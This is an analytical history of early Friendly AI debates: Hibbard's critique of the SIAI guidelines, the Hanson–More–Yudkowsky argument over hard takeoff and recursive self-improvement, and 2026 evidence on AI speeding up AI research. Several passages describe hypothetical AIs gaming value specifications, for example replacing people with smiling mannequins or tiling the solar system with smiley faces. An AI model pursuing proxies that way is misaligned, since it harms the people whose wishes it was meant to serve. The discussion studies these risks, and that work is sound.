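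Nobody had a system to test these ideas on. *Creating Friendly AI* relies on imagined conversations, small calculations and reasoning about what an AI would do. This evidence is enough to show that some designs are self-defeating, and the argument about deleting a fixed supergoal is convincing when applied to any AI that uses its current goals to plan ahead. It is not enough to show that the proposed repairs would work in a real program.

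### Hibbard's critique

The institute published its recommendations separately, as Guidelines on Friendly AI. On 9 May 2003 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist in Madison, Wisconsin, who had written a book with his own proposal for safe AI, sent a critique to SL4 and another list. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, made four objections:

1. The institute ignored politics. Corporations would build AIs that value profit and governments would build AIs that value power, unless a public movement forced them to accept regulation.
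2. The guidelines left words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" undefined, so a wealthy organisation could interpret them to suit itself.
3. Only a superintelligence could work out what the book meant by Friendliness, and nothing specified the values that would guide the AI's learning until then.
4. The book relied on Bayesian reasoning, but intelligence also requires sensory experience and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to repeat behaviour that satisfies its values.

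Yudkowsky replied the next day. He largely conceded the second objection, calling the book "confessedly incomplete". He wrote that a finished theory would have to be stated entirely in terms of physical things, the AI's sensory information, and computations it knows how to perform. He also agreed that the theory needed to specify how to teach the AI. Meanwhile, he wrote, a young AI should stay out of the real world and, if it had to act, do what its programmers said. Hibbard answered that an AI could hardly learn what humanity has in common without access to large numbers of people.

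Yudkowsky conceded nothing on politics. He thought the main danger was that someone would destroy the world by accident, by building an AI that did not do what its makers expected. He argued that anyone who understood how to give an AI chosen values could also give it fair ones, and he found it hard to believe that such a person would use the skill for something "small and mean". The point about accidents is strong, because nobody benefits from controlling an AI that does not work as intended. But the rest of his argument relies on the good character of whoever succeeds, and Hibbard had warned about that kind of trust.

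Yudkowsky then challenged supporters of regulation to name one specific, enforceable rule that would improve the odds. Hibbard replied that he based his case on how likely unsafe AI was without regulation, and he later drafted a rule at the institute's request. Ben Goertzel thought the disagreement was mainly about takeoff speed, since a soft takeoff leaves time for regulation and peer review. Hibbard expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the singularity.

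The fourth objection led to a more basic disagreement about whether causal validity semantics belonged in a theory of safety. Hibbard argued that it was instead part of intelligence, because any sufficiently intelligent mind would model the events that created it. This is only half right, because an AI could know that its goal came from a typing error and not care, and causal validity semantics was supposed to make it care.

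Hibbard wanted to build safety into the AI's initial values, starting with simple measures of human happiness that machines could learn to recognise in faces, voices and body language. The AI would develop these values through learning, as a baby's liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. Yudkowsky objected on 29 May that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such values too. The AI would appear to work well until it could replace people with the mannequins. Hibbard first replied that the AI could predict long-term effects. But better prediction only helps an AI get more of what it already values, so the problem remains if the AI values expressions of happiness themselves.

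### What Yudkowsky later rejected

According to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky looked back at his 1997 AI proposals in late 2002 and saw how dangerous they were. He wrote in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* that in 2001 he had given up the assumption that AI could not be dangerous but kept most of the strategy built on it, including the hurry to start programming. He thought he should instead have stopped and reconsidered everything.

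*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) replaced the book's account of Friendliness. The AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agree. In 2001 Yudkowsky had proposed settling basic questions of fairness by a majority vote of the combined human layers, but under the 2004 proposal a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%.

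Yudkowsky had also changed his view of how hard Friendliness was since 2002, when he estimated it at a tenth of the work. In 2004 he thought that keeping a well-specified goal constant while an AI rewrites itself was fairly straightforward in theory, and that the hard part was finding a kind of goal that "doesn't automatically wipe out the human species". For example, an AI trained to make people smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. This is another form of his objection to Hibbard. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), Hibbard welcomed the removal of the undefined terms but complained that the new theory still neglected politics before the singularity.

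Yudkowsky later set a stricter standard for self-modification too. In *What I Think, If Not Why* he wanted a guarantee strong enough to preserve an AI's values through a billion successive changes, which the 2001 design could not provide. He now regards *Creating Friendly AI* as obsolete. About ten years after it appeared, some readers in the forum thread *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ* still recommended its chapter against imagining AIs as people. According to that chapter, an AI would not resent serving humans unless somebody built resentment into it, because resentment is a product of human evolution.

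## The case against a hard takeoff

Yudkowsky designed Friendly AI for a hard takeoff partly because he thought one was likely. Max More and Robin Hanson, two of the Extropians' best-known members, had already disputed that view in September 1998. Both expected machines to become more capable than people, but doubted that such machines would improve themselves, or change the world, within weeks.

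### Max More's two doubts

In his comment for Hanson's debate, More first questioned the assumption that superintelligence would quickly follow human-level AI. He was sure that human-level AI would come, and he granted that running it faster would be easy. But he argued that a very fast human-level mind would still have a limited imagination and would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. He pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists had not managed to raise it. He saw no reason why AIs should do better without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence. He thought enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

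The second assumption was that superhuman intelligence would change everything within hours, days or at most a few weeks. Max More replied that a superintelligence would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they had to reorganise their work first. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". This objection could hold even if an AI became superintelligent overnight, because it is about what intelligence can do in the world. He made an exception for a world that already had advanced nanotechnology and robotics. Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to develop nanotechnology for itself, but he admitted that he had only an amateur's grasp of the field and relied on Drexler's claim that it was feasible.

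*Human AI to superhuman* (Yudkowsky, 1998), a reply posted on the debate's second day, called More's first doubt the best objection anyone had raised. Yudkowsky thought the failure of cognitive scientists showed little, because a brain cannot redesign itself. An AI with every human ability, he argued, would also have a computer's speed and precision, making it a much better programmer than it needed to be to improve a human-level mind. He expected a seed AI to get stuck below human level until it understood its own architecture, and then to quickly surpass people.

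Yudkowsky allowed that the speed of a takeoff could depend on computing power. A crude seed AI might need a hundred times the power of a human brain. Once it had rewritten itself efficiently, it would need only 1% of its hardware to match its old intelligence, and it could use the rest to grow. But if its programmers had written efficient code from the start, it might reach human level on a tenth of a brain's power and have no spare hardware for further growth. It could then stay at that level for years, though he thought ten was the upper limit. Such a delay followed by a sudden jump would count as a soft takeoff, so he had conceded that one was possible.

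### Hanson's lessons from past growth

Hanson's own comment addressed a simple argument for explosive growth, in which an engineer redesigns itself to be 1% smarter, does the same again slightly faster, and reaches infinite intelligence in a finite time. This works only if each 1% is as easy to find as the last, and Hanson gave several examples of gains getting harder to find. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable things first, so further schooling eventually adds less. Factory workers improve more slowly as they gain experience. Average IQ scores had risen steadily for a century without accelerating. Computers had made engineers far more capable, yet computing power was not doubling any faster, because the design problems had become harder too.

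On 8 September Hanson drew three lessons from this record:

1. People try the easy, big improvements first, which offsets the advantage of being smarter later.
2. Growth is social, since the whole world economy improves together.
3. Easy, big improvements are very rare, and most growth comes from many small ones.

He asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long stream of big wins when nothing similar ever had.

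Yudkowsky answered that his forecast came from having designed the AI, not from analogy. He expected progress to consist of "sharp snaps and bottlenecks", because each gain in intelligence would either make the AI efficient enough to sustain its self-improvement or fail to. But he also appealed to history, citing the sudden rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe.

Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, replied that such events had been jumps in growth rates, not in levels. An economy's growth rate jumps if it goes from doubling every fifteen years to doubling every year, while its level jumps if it becomes a hundred times larger in a few weeks. The Cro-Magnons did not multiply a hundredfold in a few years. Hanson thought growth might well speed up again, but that this fell far short of supporting "AI gods in a few weeks".

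Yudkowsky objected that the Cro-Magnon case lacked the right kind of feedback. Evolution made humans smarter, and smarter humans produced more culture and more people, but they did not make evolution faster. Hanson had argued that cultures do improve themselves, because they choose what to teach the young. Yudkowsky later classified this as weak self-improvement.

Hanson's first lesson should hold for AIs too, since any searcher that can tell good ideas from bad ones will try the good ones first. His second lesson is less certain to hold, because AIs might copy skills directly from one another, which people cannot do.

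### What Eurisko showed

The two men also disagreed about Lenat's Eurisko, the best existing example of a self-improving program. Yudkowsky counted it among a handful of breakthroughs in "a vast wasteland of useless failures". Hanson pointed out that Lenat himself had concluded from it that AI researchers had already found most of the big wins and now needed to collect a great many small pieces of knowledge. Lenat was doing this in Cyc, a project to write down common sense in a form that a computer could use.

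Hanson added that if AI depended on half a dozen big insights, someone could write them on one page, and anyone who understood that page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Yudkowsky wrote most of such a page in his reply, with one or two sentences for each of five systems. For Eurisko, he wrote that heuristics that apply to any domain can also apply to heuristics, and so improve themselves. He noted that the central idea of general relativity also fits into two sentences but takes years to understand. On Cyc, he wrote that "Lenat's wrong", since the project had missed all its major goals.

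Yudkowsky's comparison with general relativity supports Hanson's argument more than his own. If a big insight takes years of study to use, then using it depends mostly on the knowledge around it. Yudkowsky's argument about Cyc was stronger. Today's language models get their common sense by training on enormous amounts of text. Their success supports Lenat's view that a mind needs a great deal of knowledge, but not his method of entering it by hand.

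### Recursive Moore's law

On 18 September Hanson discussed a passage from one of Yudkowsky's web essays, which he called the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. In the passage, Moore's law means that people double the speed of computers about every two years. Once computers are as intelligent as people, they can do the research themselves. The first doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so computing power becomes infinite after four years.

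Hanson asked whose thinking was supposed to determine how fast computers improved. If it was all of humanity's, computers should have been improving three times as fast as in 1930, because the world's population had tripled, but they were not. If it was only hardware researchers', the doubling time should have fallen in proportion as their numbers grew, but it had not. He did not think that doubling their number next year would halve it. He had no figures for the number of researchers and asked whether anyone else did. Damien Sullivan added that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. He could see why this would produce exponential growth, but not why it would produce an explosion.

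Yudkowsky replied the same day that he had meant the passage as an illustration of positive feedback, not as a technical argument. He agreed that it did not describe a plausible situation, but still considered it pessimistic because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any increase in the quality of thought.

Even unlimited growth in computing power might not bring much intelligence. Another subscriber objected that the computing power needed for many search problems grows exponentially with their size, so ten times the power solves only slightly harder ones. For example, a program that considers ten options at every step needs ten times the power to look one step further ahead. Yudkowsky suggested that quantum computers could in theory handle such problems, but their known advantage in a general search is much smaller and would let this program look only about twice as far ahead.

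### The model they agreed on

Hanson kept asking for a clearer argument, and eventually wrote one out himself from Yudkowsky's explanations. It has three quantities. P is raw computing power, O is optimization (the speed and size of the code), and I is intelligence, the ability to do interesting things with code or invent new technology. A prime marks a rate of change, and a, b and c are the shares of its time that the AI spends on improving each quantity:

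- P′ = a × A(P, O, I)
- O′ = b × B(P, O, I)
- I′ = c × C(P, O, I)

The functions A, B and C give the AI's success at each kind of improvement, and each depends on all three quantities. Yudkowsky (1998) replied "Exactly" in *AI big wins*, with a small reservation about A. He assumed that a young AI could not do chip research, so P would stay constant or grow at the ordinary human rate. The AI would then alternate between raising its intelligence and optimizing its code, switching each time it got stuck. If neither helped any longer, it would wait for its programmers.

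Yudkowsky defined the Transcend Point as the point at which each gain in intelligence increases efficiency enough to produce another gain in intelligence at least as large, or at least large enough to keep the process going. He thought the AI would probably reach it when it understood its own architecture. But the equations give no reason to expect a Transcend Point, because A, B and C could be almost any functions. Hanson complained that he had expected an argument for a breakthrough but got one possibility among many.

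Hanson gave a more concrete picture, in which an AI has a list of ideas for improving itself and each idea either fails or makes it 10% better. A better AI works through the list faster, but it has already used the most promising ideas, so it must test more of them to find one that works, and each takes more effort to implement. Yudkowsky replied, "Now *that's* the kind of argument I wanted to hear!" He agreed that progress on any one list would slow down, but said the important point was that a smarter AI could write a new list. A few days later he added that if it could not, its intelligence had not risen enough.

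He argued that human progress looks smoother than this because human society contains many levels of talent, so some genius eventually gets past every bottleneck. If all physicists had the same ability, they would not discover Newton's gravitation until all of them were Newtons, and they would then get no further until they all became Einsteins. An AI would progress in similar jumps because it has a single level of intelligence, though he admitted that this need not be strictly true.

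Hanson replied that the same argument about lists of ideas applies to fundamental changes of architecture, because the programmer tries the best ideas first there too. A new list is still subject to this argument, and its ideas must also be good enough to justify the extra work they take. The Darwin Gödel Machine experiment showed that a better improver can write a better list, but not how many times in a row this can happen.

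### Flat, sharp or in between

Yudkowsky had a mathematical reason for expecting extremes. If a mind's rate of improvement depends on how good it already is, then y′ = f(y). He claimed that for any reasonable function f the resulting curve is "either flat or sharp". A simple family of functions, y′ = y<sup>k</sup> starting from y = 1, is enough to test this:

| k | Solution | How long each doubling takes |
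|---|---|---|
| 2 | y = 1/(1 − t), infinite at t = 1 | Half as long as the one before |
| 1 | y = e<sup>t</sup> | The same as the one before |
| ½ | y = (1 + t/2)² | About 1.4 times as long as the one before |
| 0 | y = 1 + t | Twice as long as the one before |

Growth is explosive for every k above 1, exponential at 1, and slower than exponential below 1. Recursive Moore's law is the case k = 2. With k = ½ the mind keeps improving forever at a pace that is neither flat nor sharp, so the claim is false as Yudkowsky stated it. His own message contains another counterexample, since he described ordinary technological progress by t′ = t, which gives steady exponential growth. He preferred t′ = e<sup>t</sup> for a world where technology raises intelligence, but that equation reaches infinity in a finite time only because he chose a function that grows so quickly.

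He had a better argument about timescales. Computers and brains run at such different speeds that it would be a coincidence if an AI improved itself at a pace convenient for people. He thought a given design would either use up its potential within a few hours or get bogged down in a run lasting centuries. Exponential growth with a doubling time of one hour would look abrupt to the AI's programmers. But the argument applies to thinking and rewriting code, and much less to the experiments and outside cooperation that More had in mind.

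Hanson's 10% improvements show how much small differences matter. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each success makes the AI work 10% faster, and each further success takes a fixed percentage more work than the last.

- **5% more work.** Each step takes 1.05/1.10, or about 95%, of the time of the one before. The times add up to only 22 times the first, so if the first step takes a month, infinitely many fit into 22 months. Physical limits would of course stop the process before that.
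- **10% more work.** The extra speed exactly cancels the extra work. Every step takes a month, and growth is exponential.
- **20% more work.** Each step takes about 9% longer than the one before. After fifty successes the AI is 117 times as fast as it was at the start, but the next step takes over six years.

In the equation, these cases correspond to k values of about 1.5, 1 and 0.1. Nobody on the list had data that could distinguish between them. In 2008, Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues argued on a blog about the same returns to self-improvement, and Yudkowsky wrote a long paper about them in 2013.

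### Code or language first

On SL4, Ben Goertzel asked in what order an AI would acquire its skills, which the equations leave out. In February 2002 he distinguished three levels of self-modification. A mind might learn new ways of learning while its machinery stays fixed, as people do, or it might adjust the properties of its neurons, or it might replace the neurons altogether. Yudkowsky classed the first as weak self-improvement and the other two as strong.

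That June, in a thread called "How hard a Singularity?", Goertzel argued that an AI would understand human knowledge well before it could drastically rewrite itself. He thought language needs broad experience but mostly simple thinking, while programming needs inferences too complex for most people. He expected an AI to learn programming and mathematics largely as people do, by studying others' code and proofs and working with experienced colleagues.

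Yudkowsky found this "extremely odd". He wrote that source code is right next to an AI, while human language is "in another galaxy by comparison". An AI can experiment with code quickly and find its own solutions without understanding the outside world. He doubted that it would pick up human ways of thinking just by interacting with people, and he predicted that nothing would happen if Goertzel did not know in advance how that would work.

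The speed of takeoff depends partly on whether an AI masters code or language first. If code comes first, the AI can already rewrite itself by the time it can talk like a person, and little time need pass between human-level and vastly superhuman intelligence. Goertzel pointed this out himself, and Yudkowsky agreed. If language comes first, people may live with articulate machines for years before the machines can redesign themselves. Goertzel was right about the order, since language models held fluent conversations several years before agents like the Darwin Gödel Machine usefully rewrote their own code. He was also largely right about the method, since the models learned both skills mainly from human examples.

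### Whether AI now speeds up AI research

In 1998 nobody could measure how much an AI contributed to building the next one. AI systems now do part of that work, so researchers can at least see which parts they do well. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (2026) compares easy improvements with deeper ones. An AI system called TTT-Discover rewrote a piece of low-level code used in AlphaFold, a program that predicts the structure of proteins, and beat the best human version by more than 15%. The experts who had set the task noted that its strategy resembled that of the best humans, "but executed better". By contrast, people invented Muon, a 2024 training method that was one of the deeper advances in a public contest to train a small language model quickly. Muon cut the training time by 21% in one step, and a single gain of that size counts against the strictest reading of Hanson's third lesson.

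*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a harder test. Researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results. Although two papers are a small sample, the agents failed at finding and testing good new ideas, which is the part of research that Yudkowsky's new lists depend on.

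The most direct evidence on overall progress comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October. It found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

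The next month, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded different, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Faisal (2026) adds in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that he did not claim that the loop runs on its own. The company had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but these were variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth, so the number of launches is weak evidence of how fast intelligence is growing.

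Both statements can be true, because AI may be helping a great deal while the remaining problems get harder at about the same rate. Hanson said this had happened to engineers as their computers improved, and he would have predicted a steady index. The steady index is also consistent with Yudkowsky's view, since he expected no runaway growth while programmers still supplied most of the ideas. Their forecasts differ about what happens once AI can do the research without people, and Google DeepMind's figures come from before that point.
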